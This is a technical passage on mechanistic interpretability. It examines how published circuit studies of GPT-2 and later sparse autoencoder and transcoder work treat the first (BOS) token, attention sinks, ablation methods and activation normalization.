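The main argument for mean ablation is that a circuit study is meant to find what is specific to a task. Wang and colleagues wanted to know how GPT-2 chooses between two names, rather than how it produces English in general. A constant that the model needs for every text would belong to every circuit and wouldn't help explain that choice. Li and Subramani found overlapping circuits, which show how uninformative such shared components can be.

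Zero ablation also puts the model in states that never occur in normal use. After the change to two values in LLaMA2-13B, the model fails at everything, so its failure on any one task is weak evidence of how it performs that task. Mean ablation usually stays closer to normal activity, but it has the same problem to a lesser degree. The average of many name vectors is not the vector of any name, and Li and Janson point out that almost any change to one internal component produces a combination of values that never occurs in normal use.

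The 87% score for the IOI circuit therefore applies when every head outside the circuit produces its average output for the template, the MLP layers run normally and the first position is untouched. Under those conditions, the 26 heads reproduce most of the model's average preference for the correct name over the other.

The score does not imply that the 26 heads could do the task if the rest of the model produced nothing, or that the averaged components are unimportant. It also doesn't imply that the circuit would produce a name, because anything that raises or lowers both names' logits equally cancels in the logit difference. The full model gives the correct name a probability of 49%, but a circuit could match its logit difference while giving both names a very low probability.

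To find out whether the circuit needs the attention sink, a researcher would have to intervene on the first position. One way is to block attention to it in only the 26 heads, which would leave the sink available to the rest of the model. If the logit difference then fell, this would show that the circuit depends on a position that the original test could not have identified as necessary.

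## 2022 to 2024: what published circuits said about the first token

An ablation that cancels constants can't measure how much a circuit depends on the first position. Researchers can still report how much the circuit's heads attend to that position and when they stop attending to it, and five well-known circuit studies differ in how much of this they cover. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue repeated sequences, in 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues (2022) described the IOI circuit. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) found a circuit that fills in argument names in Python docstrings. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, explained how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues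 (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, described what one head in GPT-2 small does on ordinary web text.

| Study | BOS token supplied | First position in attention plots or scores | Ablation | Layer normalization | Text on attention to the first position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads (Olsson and colleagues) | Yes in the attention test, omitted from the copying test by mistake | Adds nothing to the attention score | Zero ablation with attention patterns held fixed | Treated as a rescaling of the logits | An invited comment includes it in the head's description |
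| IOI (Wang and colleagues) | Not checked | Not checked | Mean ablation | Not ablated; folding not checked | Not checked |
| Docstring (Heimersheim and Janiak) | Yes | Shown for some heads | Resample ablation | Silent | Calls a head inactive when it attends only to BOS |
| Greater-than (Hanna and colleagues) | Yes | Labelled in the attention plot | Resample ablation of single paths | Left running; one check confirms that ignoring it was harmless | Silent |
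| Copy suppression (McDougall and colleagues) | Yes | Excluded when choosing the most-attended tokens | Mostly mean ablation | Folded; scale frozen in one experiment | Silent on how much attention BOS receives |

In the induction study, Olsson and colleagues used zero ablation, which removes constants, but they also froze the attention patterns. They first ran the model normally and saved every pattern, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the other heads forced to use the saved patterns. Later heads therefore attended to the first position exactly as before, even if the missing head had helped direct their attention there. Freezing the patterns suited their question because, in a model without MLP layers, it makes a head's effect on the logits almost linear. They also warned that in models with MLP layers, removing a head might break some neurons just by shifting their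 effective bias. The same concern about constants led Wang and colleagues to use mean ablation.

### Induction heads on ordinary text

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and raise that token's logit. Using random tokens rules out heads that rely only on learned associations between words. But every token after the first pass has an earlier match, so the definition doesn't cover what the head does when there is no match.

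The first position matters even in this test. According to a footnote in the paper, some heads that match repeated text in real documents would score anomalously low without a start token. Olsson and colleagues forgot to include a start token when they measured copying.

In an invited comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, comes closer to describing the whole head. Scherlis replaced an induction head's attention scores with a simple rule: attend to the first token and to exact matches. The rule recovered about 65% of the loss difference between the intact model and one without the head. Adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. Scherlis gives no figure for a rule without the first token, so that token's share of the 65% is unknown.

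Redwood's post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that the induction heads in a model with two attention layers often attend to the first token when the current token has not appeared before. Redwood then tested the standard explanation of these heads by resample-ablating everything irrelevant under that explanation. On tokens where induction tends to help, replacing the heads' output with their output on another text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The standard explanation recovered only 35% of that difference. A much more elaborate explanation, which uses the last three tokens and includes several other first-layer heads, recovered 89%.

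These tests leave the first position unchanged, but they change the queries, which set the scores of both the first token and the matching token. Queries were the weakest part of the standard explanation. Simplifying only the queries recovered 51% of the loss, compared with 79% for the keys and 90% for the values. Some of the shortfall could come from heads shifting attention away from the first position at the wrong moment, but the tests do not separate this from attending to the wrong token.

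*Some common confusion about induction heads* says that the standard circuit is probably the best short description of these heads, but that they use many more paths than it includes.

The blog post *Attention sink* gives a small demonstration in GPT-2. Its author selected the heads that scored at least 0.4 on repeated random tokens, then ran the model on 128 tokens of ordinary text. All of these heads put an overwhelming share of their attention on the first token. One short sample can't establish how often this happens, but the result agrees with Redwood's description. It is also compatible with the claim of Olsson and colleagues that induction heads account for much of in-context learning, because a head can attend to the first token at most positions and still provide most of the benefit at the few where text repeats.

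### A head that rests on the BOS token

A docstring is the text inside a Python function that documents it. Suppose a function takes the arguments "load", "size" and "files", and the docstring describes one argument per line, each introduced by "param". After the lines for "load" and "size", the next "param" should be followed by "files". Heimersheim and Janiak studied this task in a small model with four attention layers and no MLP layers. They used a harder version with extra arguments, so that the model could not rely on counting lines. Their circuit has eight heads. When all other heads were resample-ablated, the model chose the right name in 42% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model and 17% by chance.

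In this circuit, head 1.4 (layer 1, head 4, counting from zero) acts as an induction head at the last "param", where it attends to the name that followed the previous "param". At a comma in the function's definition, it attends to the name just before the comma.

To find out what determines which of the head's two behaviors occurs, Heimersheim and Janiak gave the model short prompts: the BOS token, a chosen token, three random words, and the chosen token again. When the chosen token was "param", the head attended to the word that had followed it the first time. When it was a comma, the head attended to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. For most ordinary words, such as "lemon" or "oil", the head attended only to the BOS token, which they interpreted as the head being inactive.

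In the "lemon" prompt, this head rests because the current token is of the wrong kind, even though "lemon" appears twice and so provides a match. The heads in Redwood's model often rest because there is nothing to match. The kind of token is only part of the condition, because after an equals sign the comma seemed to trigger induction instead. Later work sorted about 5 million rows of this head's attention patterns and found many more behaviours.

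Whether "inactive" is accurate depends on the BOS token's value vector, whose length Heimersheim and Janiak do not report. This matters because attention to BOS carries information in two other heads in the circuit.

Head 0.4 gives the BOS token a high attention score and all other tokens roughly the same lower score. As the text gets longer, the other tokens together take more of the attention. If BOS has a score of 3 and every other token a score of 0, BOS receives 0.67 of the attention at position 10 and 0.33 at position 40. The head's output therefore indicates how far into the text a token is, and head 1.4 uses this to attend more to the most recent docstring line. When Heimersheim and Janiak exchanged head 0.4's attention patterns between two lines, head 1.4 attended more to the other line instead. Exchanging the model's ordinary position information had little effect.

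Head 1.2 attends to earlier copies of a name and to BOS, and only the amount of attention on BOS affected performance. The effect was small. Replacing the head's output at the names in the docstring lowered the logit difference by 0.12, from an average of 0.5.

Heimersheim and Janiak note that head 0.4 is essential but does not show up in their patching experiments. Their altered prompts left token positions unchanged, so, as in the Tracr example, patching could not detect a head that tracks position. They found the head only because they asked how head 1.4 distinguishes one line from another.

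*Docstring official* documents code that re-creates the docstring circuit for other researchers. Where the original left token positions unspecified, the code includes those from the first relevant argument name to the last "param", which excludes the BOS position. Excluding BOS makes no difference under resample ablation but could matter a great deal under zero ablation.

### When a head suppresses a copy

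Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression and argue that it accounts for at least 76.9% of what the head does on web text. They acknowledge that they do not explain precisely when or how strongly the head does this.

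Part of their evidence comes from the weights. They calculated the head's attention score for every pair of a predicted token and an attended token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the highest score went to the predicted token itself. This shows which word the head selects, but it doesn't show how much attention that word receives, because the comparison omits the first position. For a head at position $i$, let $Z$ be the sum of $e^{s_{ij}}$ over all positions except the first. The share of attention that leaves the first position is

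$$1 - A_{i0} = \frac{Z}{e^{s_{i0}} + Z} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,s_{i0} - \ln Z}}$$

The first token receives less than half of the attention when $\ln Z$ exceeds $s_{i0}$. In the background example, the first token had a score of 6. If one of the other ten tokens has a score of 5 and the rest have 0, that token receives 0.26 of the attention. If its score is 10, it receives 0.98. It ranks first among the ten in both cases, so a test based on ranks gives the same result.

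McDougall and colleagues also left out the head's query and key biases, because including them hardly changed the ranks. Leaving out the key bias never changes the attention pattern, because the bias adds the same amount to every score at a given query position and softmax cancels it. But the query bias $b_Q$ adds $b_Q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{head}}$, which differs from token to token, so it could raise the BOS token's score considerably without changing the order of ordinary words.

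The 76.9% figure comes from an ablation that tries to keep only copy suppression. It treats the head's output as a sum of contributions from the tokens it attends to. At each position, it keeps the contributions from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts will come next, and only the part of each that lowers the token's own logit. Averages replace everything else. McDougall and colleagues then measured how far the model's output probabilities moved (the KL divergence, $D$) and compared this with mean ablation of the head's direct effect on the output:

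$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{D_{\text{mean ablation}}}$$

The remaining contributions keep the model's own attention weights, so the test takes the strength of the head's response from the model instead of predicting it. Filtering the attended tokens in this way, while leaving the contributions themselves intact, explained 95.2% of the effect, compared with only 25% when the researchers calculated the attention from how strongly the model was predicting each word.

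McDougall and colleagues raised the 25% to 61% by counting related words as matches and by fitting a scale and a bias to the score of every token in the vocabulary. A fitted bias can move a word's score up or down relative to the first position, so part of the gain may come from estimating the threshold. But they also found other causes of failure, since many of the remaining failures involved capitalized words and the head's queries respond to more than the predicted word. The gap between 61% and 95.2% is therefore a generous upper limit on what a better account of the first position could add.

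The paper gives some indirect evidence of how much the head attends to BOS. McDougall and colleagues took the 5% of cases where the head helps most and selected the two tokens, other than BOS, that received the most attention. These received 0.21 each on average, so more than half of the attention went elsewhere even in these cases. The paper doesn't report how much of it went to BOS.

GPT-2's end-of-text token, which serves as BOS, is also on the paper's list of the tokens the head suppresses least. This is weak evidence that BOS is a harmless resting place for attention. The list covers only whether attending to a token lowers that token's own logit, and the calculation used the token's vector after the first MLP layer, which may differ greatly from the vector at the first position by layer 10.

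A full account of head 10.7 would explain what in the query lowers the BOS score, or raises the other scores, enough to move attention away from BOS. It would also identify the earlier components that produce the first position's key and value vectors, since the threshold for moving attention away depends on the key, and what the head outputs while attending to BOS depends on the value. Researchers could test the account by changing the BOS key for this head alone. If a higher BOS score made the head suppress the same words less often, the published description of what it suppresses would still hold, and the key would partly explain when it suppresses them.

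### What the omissions cost

None of these tests shows that leaving out the first position made a published claim false. The closest case is the copying test without a start token, a measurement flaw that Olsson and colleagues reported themselves. The standard explanation of induction is incomplete, but Redwood recovered most of the missing loss by adding other paths through the model, without changing the first position.

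The copy suppression account is incomplete, as the paper states. This mainly makes it harder to predict the head's behaviour on new text, since the account describes the effect well once the head is attending to a word. Head 1.4 is also hard to predict on new text, because the experiments give several triggers but no general rule.

Other claims hold for the task studied. On the sentences used to find the IOI circuit, head 10.7 lowers the correct name's score, which McDougall and colleagues later explained as one instance of copy suppression.

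The greater-than study is also specific to its task. Hanna and colleagues measured the total probability of valid end years minus that of invalid ones. The full model scored 81.7%. A circuit of seven heads and four MLP layers scored 72.7% when the rest of the model received the same sentence with a start year ending in 01. The heads attend to the start year and pass it on, and the MLP layers raise the probability of later years. Like other comparisons of matched prompts, this one cannot measure what the first position contributes. The circuit can explain why GPT-2 gives 40 a higher probability than 20 after 1732 without including that contribution.

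The heads attend to the start year less when it ends in 01. Replacing their queries and keys with those from the 01 sentences lowered performance by 15%, so the substitution changes how strongly the heads respond as well as which year they pass on. The attention lost from the year must go to other tokens. The first position is an obvious candidate, but the paper doesn't report which tokens receive it.

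Hanna and colleagues do not know why GPT-2 also uses the circuit when it shouldn't. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", for example, the model still predicts numbers above 32. Comparing the heads' attention to the first position on prompts that do and do not trigger the circuit would show whether the mistake begins in the heads or in the MLP layers that read from them.

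## 2023 to 2025: sparse autoencoders trained without the first token

The circuits described so far consist of whole attention heads and MLP layers. Since 2023, researchers have also tried to explain language models in smaller units, the latents of sparse autoencoders. The latents an autoencoder learns depend on the activations it is trained on, and researchers often leave out the first token's activations.

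### Why one token can dominate the loss

For an activation vector $x$, a sparse autoencoder calculates the latent strengths $f(x)$ and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as follows:

$$f(x) = g(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one latent. The function $g$ sets weak latents to zero. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained more than 400 autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models. Their version of $g$, called JumpReLU, keeps a latent's value if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent. They minimized the loss

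$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

where the second term counts the active latents and $\lambda$ sets the price of each one.

The first term squares the error, so long vectors count far more than short ones. Suppose one token in 1,000 has a norm of 3,000 and the rest have a norm of 10. The squared norm of the long vector is 9,000,000, which is 98.9% of the total, while those of the other 999 add up to 99,900. An error of 10.5% of the long vector's length adds as much to this term as failing to rebuild the other 999 vectors at all, so training would reduce the long vector's error first.

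How long this lasts depends on how much the vector varies. If it is the same in every text, one latent pointing in its direction can reconstruct it with no error. If it varies by 6% of its length, as the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B did, the remaining squared error could be as high as 32,400, about a third of the squared size of all the other vectors combined. The actual error would probably be smaller, because most of the variation is in the size of a few coordinates, which a latent can match by changing its strength.

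Lieberum and colleagues also multiply all activations by one fixed number before training. This scaling leaves each token's share of the loss unchanged, whereas dropping the first token removes that token's share.

### What Gemma Scope leaves out

Lieberum and colleagues did not collect activations from BOS tokens, end-of-sequence (EOS) tokens or padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a standard length. They calculated their quality scores on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and left out special tokens there too, so the published scores describe only ordinary tokens. They also left special tokens out of their counts of how often each latent is active.

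One score for sparse autoencoders is the rise in the language model's loss when reconstructed activations replace the real ones. Even if the average leaves out predictions made at special tokens, a bad reconstruction at the first position would still affect every later prediction. Anyone repeating the test therefore needs to keep the original activation there.

The team applied the same reasoning to Google's instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. They placed the standard opening of a user's turn before each document and the standard opening of the model's turn after it. They dropped every token in the user's opening from the training data, because these tokens have much larger norms and are the same in every document. They kept the opening of the model's turn, because its activations vary with the document before it.

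*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the project to the Gemma 3 models. It describes the training only where it differs from the earlier method. It mentions new sources of text and chat data but no change in which tokens were kept, so the first token is presumably still excluded. The reason to exclude it is stronger in Gemma 3, where the largest activation that Chen, Tian and colleagues measured was 696,320. If one token in 1,000 carried such a value, the other 999 would need a typical norm of about 22,000 to make up half of the total squared norm.

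### Three rules for dropping tokens

The software libraries that other researchers use leave more of this decision to the user. An earlier version of SAELens, a library for training sparse autoencoders, can optionally put a BOS token at the start of every row of text, and it sends the activations from all positions to the training buffer unfiltered. The sample run in *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, a newer SAELens guide, uses rows of 256 tokens. At that length, the long vector in the example above would hold 99.7% of the total squared size. The guide's list of core options includes settings for row length and rescaling but not one for dropping special tokens.

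According to a copy of its changelog on Safety CLI, SAELens later let users select activations by sequence position, so they can start at position 1. The pipeline described in *Train Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the llamascopium library, can "filter unnecessary tokens", but the guide's basic example sets no such filter.

A researcher can drop tokens by position, by type or by size, and the three rules remove different things:

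| Rule | What it can miss | What it can remove needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Drop position 0 | Massive activations at later tokens, such as the first full stop in LLaMA2-7B | Almost nothing |
| Drop special tokens | The first position in texts without a BOS token, and later full stops | BOS tokens in the middle of a row |
| Drop vectors above a size limit | Massive activations too small to lift the vector over the limit | Vectors that are long for a reason worth studying |

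The second rule works for Gemma Scope if every text begins with a BOS token. It would work less well for GPT-2, because many researchers run that model without one. Rules based on position and rules based on token type also give different results when a row contains several documents. In the older SAELens code, a document that starts partway through a row keeps its own BOS token, which may not have the same activations as a BOS token at position 0.

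### The gap in accounts of attention heads

Latents let researchers describe attention in terms of features. Write $d_a$ for the direction of latent $a$ and $\sigma_i$ for the normalization scale at position $i$. If the reconstructions at positions $i$ and $j$ are good, the head's attention score is approximately

$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sigma_i \sigma_j \sqrt{d_{head}}} \sum_{a,b} f_a(x_i)\, f_b(x_j)\, (W_Q d_a) \cdot (W_K d_b)$$

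plus terms from the biases. Each term pairs a latent at the attending token with a latent at the token that receives attention. A researcher might find, for example, that a head attends from tokens with a latent for opening brackets to tokens with a latent for function names.

A dictionary trained without the first position has no latents fitted to the vector there, so the formula doesn't work for $s_{i0}$. An account built from such latents can therefore explain which word a head selects, but not when the head stops attending to the first position. The published description of head 10.7 in GPT-2 has the same limitation.

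What the heads copy from the first position is less of a problem. Lieberum and colleagues trained some of their autoencoders on the combined output of the attention heads. At an ordinary token, that output includes $A_{i0}v_0$, the first token's value vector multiplied by its attention weight, so the training data contain it even though the first position is missing. If a head is idle at nearly every token, this contribution hardly changes, and the autoencoder's bias $b_{dec}$ can absorb it. Researchers who look only at active latents then won't see it.

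There is a fairly simple way to fill the gap in the scores. With a BOS token always at position 0, the first key vector $k_0$ is the same in every text, so a researcher can record it once and break down only the query:

$$s_{i0} \approx \frac{1}{\sigma_i \sqrt{d_{head}}} \sum_{a} f_a(x_i)\,(W_Q d_a) \cdot k_0$$

again plus bias terms. Each term gives the amount by which one latent at the attending token raises or lowers the score of the first position. This works as written for GPT-2. Llama and Gemma models also rotate queries and keys according to their positions, so there the calculation has to allow for the distance between the two tokens. The exclusion therefore leaves a gap in the dictionary that researchers can work around, provided they remember that the first position belongs in the account.

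### Circuit tracing with transcoders

Feature-level circuit analysis usually relies on transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders. A transcoder reads the normalized input of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output from a few active latents, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders for every layer and recommended them for circuit analysis. Freezing the attention patterns makes the direct connections between the latents of two transcoders linear, so it is much easier to trace how one latent affects another.

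Freezing the attention pattern keeps the weight on the first position from the original run, as in the ablations by Olsson and colleagues. The resulting circuit can show that a latent at one token affects a latent at another through a particular head, but not why the head attended there instead of to the first position, because the pattern is an input to the analysis. To explain that, a researcher has to analyse the attention scores separately.

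Training without the first token also leaves out the computation at the first position. MLP layers write much of the massive activation, and a transcoder trained without BOS activations has not learned how they do this. Normalization keeps the transcoder's input at the first position moderate in size, but the output it should predict can be enormous. A traced circuit that includes the first position would have to treat most of this output as unexplained error or use latents fitted to other tokens.

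As with matched prompts, the two omissions may not matter for a question such as why a model answers "Austin" instead of "Sacramento". They matter more for explaining why a head is active on one prompt and inactive on another.

### What a dictionary returns at the first position

A dictionary still returns latents when applied to a position it was never trained on. Suppose the long vector, with a norm of 3,000, has 4,096 coordinates. Its dot product with a random unit vector typically has a size of about 3,000/64, or 47. An ordinary vector of norm 10 would give only 10, even if it matched a latent's encoder direction perfectly.

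With JumpReLU, almost every latent whose direction points even slightly towards the long vector would therefore exceed its threshold, so close to half of the latents would be active. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, the smallest size in Gemma Scope, that is about 8,000 at once, most of them more strongly active than any ordinary token could make them. One of Gemma Scope's autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B normally has about 50 active latents per token. Real latents don't point in random directions, so the true count could be very different, but nothing in the training data limits it.

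The problem is harder to notice in a TopK autoencoder, another common design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents and sets the rest to zero. If that number is 50, the autoencoder would return 50 latents at the first position, as it does everywhere else, even if none of them had any connection to their usual meaning.

Researchers commonly label a latent by collecting the tokens that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. If a sparse autoencoder was trained without the BOS token but the search included it, that token could be the top result for thousands of unrelated latents. A researcher who excludes the token from training therefore has good reason to exclude it from the search too, and to treat any latent reported at that position as meaningless unless there is separate evidence for it.

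### How frequent inputs shape a dictionary

The BOS token would also be by far the most repeated item in the training data. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) studied the effects of such repetition in *Tokenized SAEs*. They point out that each training prompt supplies one activation for BOS alone and another for BOS plus one token. They trained autoencoders for GPT-2 on about 300 million tokens, in rows of 256. If every row begins with BOS, about 1.2 million of the training examples are copies of the same vector.

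Common words and short phrases recur less often than BOS, but still often enough to fill much of a dictionary. In a widely used set of autoencoders for GPT-2, Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70% mainly reconstruct common pairs. Reconstruction error was lower for more frequent tokens. Lieberum and colleagues found a related pattern in Gemma 2 9B, where reconstruction error was close to zero at the first few tokens of a text, which have few possible contexts, and rose quickly after that.

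Dooms and Wilhelm's solution was to give each token its own entry in a lookup table and add that entry to the reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} + W_{lookup}(t)$$

The latents then only have to account for the effect of context. Tokenized autoencoders matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active latents, and reached the same error 6 to 10 times faster. The researchers also scored 20 latents from each of several autoencoders without knowing which was which, a sample they acknowledge is small. Average complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale for the TopK version.

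The same idea offers an alternative to dropping the first token. An extra table entry for position 0 could hold the BOS vector, which would then use no latents and cause no error. The reconstruction would cover the whole text, with the first position labelled as a constant.

### A constant vector leaves little to decompose

To initialize the lookup table, Dooms and Wilhelm needed an activation that represents each token by itself. They ran the model on each token preceded by BOS and took the activation at the second position. Running the token alone would have put it at position 0.

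A follow-up to their work compared these choices in several models. It measured how closely each candidate resembled the token's activations in real text, using 50 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The token alone at position 0 was the worst match in every model, worse even than a fixed, unrelated token placed after BOS. The choice also affected training. Of six tokenized autoencoders for GPT-2 with differently filled tables, the one that used single tokens had the highest error.

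The follow-up also recorded activations from 1,024 texts in three models. At position 0, the coordinates differed widely from one another but barely changed from text to text. If the texts all began with BOS, this result follows from the causal mask. The comparison of single tokens is better evidence because the token at position 0 varied, and the model still largely overrode each token's usual representation. This agrees with Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that the vectors of different tokens at position 0 of GPT-2 pointed in almost the same direction.

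The best argument for leaving the first token out is that a sparse autoencoder would probably learn little from it. A sparse autoencoder learns to separate directions from examples in which they occur in different combinations. If five components always write the same five vectors at the first position, their sum never changes, so the training data contain nothing that would separate them. The penalty on active latents then favours using a single latent for the whole sum. If Lieberum and colleagues had kept the BOS token, each dictionary would probably have gained one latent that marked the first position, which researchers can already identify without it.

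The argument is about what a dictionary could learn and doesn't address how much the model depends on the vector. A constant vector can have several parts with different functions, such as one that attracts attention and another that keeps the value vector short. To separate them, researchers would have to examine the model components that write each part or change one part at a time.

The argument also applies to the tokens that open a user's turn at the start of a chat, since they are the same in every conversation. It applies less well to EOS tokens, because their activations can reflect all the text before them. Dropping EOS tokens matters little if the text ends there, since no later token can attend to them. The argument doesn't apply to the markers between turns, because their activations depend on all the preceding text.

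### Special tokens in chat models

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, tested dictionaries that do include special tokens. They trained autoencoders on seven Llama and Qwen chat models using FAST (finetuning-aligned sequential training), which runs each conversation through the model separately, with the markers that show who is speaking. They compared FAST with the usual practice of joining texts and cutting them into blocks of 2,048 tokens, once with web text and once with the same conversations.

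For one Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder, training on web text gave a squared error on special tokens 23 times as high as training with FAST, while training on conversations cut into blocks gave an error 1.8 times as high. For a JumpReLU version, the ratios were 54 and 3.2. Most of the difference is therefore between web text, which rarely contains special tokens, and chat data. This is direct evidence that autoencoders reconstruct special tokens poorly when those tokens are rare in the training data, although web text and chat data also differ in the rest of their text.

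The effect on the model's predictions was not always proportional to the size of the error. In Llama-3.1-8B, with both methods limited to 2,048 tokens, FAST reduced the squared error on special tokens to about a sixth of what it was when training on conversations in blocks. The change in the model's output probabilities at those tokens, measured by KL divergence, fell only to a little over half of its value with blocks.

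The first position may explain part of the improvement in the Qwen models. Their chat format has no BOS token, so under FAST the marker that opens a turn is at position 0 of every conversation, where a massive activation is likely. When conversations are instead cut into blocks, position 0 can hold any token. A score that pools all special tokens can't separate better reconstruction of the attention sink from better reconstruction of later markers.

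Li and colleagues then steered the models with their FAST autoencoders. They chose latents related to the markers, added a multiple of each latent's direction to the residual stream, and ran the models on 1,010 instructions. Multiples of 15 to 50 made the answers more relevant and engaging, while multiples above 100 led to repetition. Li and colleagues suggest that these latents "encode essential reasoning capabilities".

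The experiment does not establish that conclusion. The markers cue a chat model to answer a user, so strengthening them could make it behave more like an assistant without improving its reasoning. Steering ordinary latents by the same amounts would show whether the markers are special. The result is still a reason to keep role markers in the training data of chat-model dictionaries, since the markers' directions affect the answers. It is weak evidence about the BOS token because the markers that Li and colleagues give as examples, unlike BOS, introduce speakers and recur throughout a conversation.

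## 2024 to 2026: activations normalized before dictionary training

Unlike dropping the first token, normalizing activations keeps it in a dictionary's training data, but can change how much the token influences training. Researchers usually normalize because vectors in different layers differ greatly in length. Naihin and Stambler (2026) report in *Size Doesn't Matter* that typical lengths in Qwen3-8B are about 58 in layer 9 and 407 in layer 27. The same relative error, when squared, is therefore about 49 times larger in layer 27, while the number of active latents stays the same. A penalty per active latent that suits one layer would be far too high or too low in the other. After normalization, researchers can reuse the same training settings in many layers and models.

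### What each scheme keeps

The simplest scheme, which Lieberum and colleagues used for Gemma Scope, divides every activation by one fixed number, $x/c$. This preserves relative sizes between tokens and between coordinates. But the choice of $c$ is sensitive to long vectors. In the earlier example, one token in 1,000 had a norm of 3,000 and the rest had a norm of 10. If a researcher chooses $c$ so that the average squared norm is 1, then $c$ is about 95 and the ordinary vectors shrink to a norm of about 0.1. Without the long vector, $c$ is 10 and they have a norm of 1. Excluding the BOS token therefore also keeps it from inflating $c$ and shrinking the other vectors.

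A second option is to divide each token's vector by its length, $x/\|x\|$, so that every token has the same length. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) does this for OpenAI's dictionaries of GPT-2 and GPT-4, after subtracting the mean of each vector's coordinates. Apart from a constant factor, this is layer normalization without the learned gain and bias. Each token now has a squared norm of 1, so the token that held 98.9% of the total squared norm holds 0.1%. The coordinates within each token still differ in size.

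Standardizing works on coordinates instead of tokens:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate $i$ over many tokens. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, estimated them from 50,000 activations before training dictionaries on Gemma and Llama models. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) also uses a mean and standard deviation from the training set. Standardizing gives all coordinates the same typical size. A token with unusually large values in every coordinate stays large, but a spike in a single coordinate shrinks. If a coordinate is 3,000 at one token in 1,000 and close to zero elsewhere, its standard deviation is about 95, so the spike becomes about 32. With 4,096 coordinates, that token then accounts for only 0.12% of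 the total squared size of the 1,000 tokens. The ordinary values in the same coordinate shrink too, because standardizing also divides them by 95.

Subtracting the mean alone, $x - \mu$, removes each coordinate's constant offset across tokens and leaves its variation unchanged. The spike only falls from 3,000 to 2,997.

The last scheme leaves the activations alone and divides each token's squared error by its squared norm:

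$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{\|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2}{\|x_t\|^2}$$

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) used this loss in *ScopeSAE* because they trained one dictionary on vectors from several layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. But they had already standardized each vector across its own coordinates, which gives every vector a squared norm of almost exactly $d$, the number of coordinates. The division therefore changes their loss only by a constant factor, although it would matter a great deal on raw activations.

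The schemes treat massive activations and outlier dimensions differently:

| Scheme | Size differences between tokens | Size differences between coordinates | Massive activation (3,000 at one token in 1,000) | Outlier dimension (about 1,000 at every token, varying by 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scalar | Survive | Survive | Dominates the loss | Dominates every vector |
| Unit length per token | Erased | Survive within each token | Dominates only its own vector | Dominates every vector |
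| Standardizing each coordinate | Survive, but single spikes shrink | Erased | Shrinks to about 32 | Becomes ordinary |
| Subtracting the mean | Survive | Survive, except for constant offsets | Dominates the loss | Becomes ordinary |
| Dividing the loss by the squared norm | Survive in the data, erased in the loss | Survive | Dominates only its own vector | Dominates every vector |

Some researchers mix these approaches. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) describes data in which the longest vector was about 15 times the median length, and caps norms at about the 95th percentile. This keeps the differences in norm among most tokens but removes them among the top 5%.

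### Dead latents and the mean

A latent is dead if it never activates. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained the same TopK autoencoder design on models of language, images, proteins and DNA. Almost no latents were dead for GPT-2, but 72% were dead for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

They traced the difference to outlier dimensions. When training starts, the score of latent $i$ on input $x$ is the dot product of $x$ with the latent's encoder direction $w_i$, which splits into two parts:

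$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

A coordinate that barely changes between inputs adds nearly the same amount to a latent's score every time. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 and the others vary by about 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on that coordinate gets about 10 added to its score, so it is always active. A latent with a weight of −0.01 gets about 10 subtracted and is never active.

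Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by the ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. They rescale each token before measuring $\gamma$, because a few very long tokens would otherwise inflate $\sigma$ and hide the outliers. For a TopK autoencoder that keeps $k$ of $n$ latents, they derive the share that is dead at the start:

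$$P(\text{dead}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right) - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

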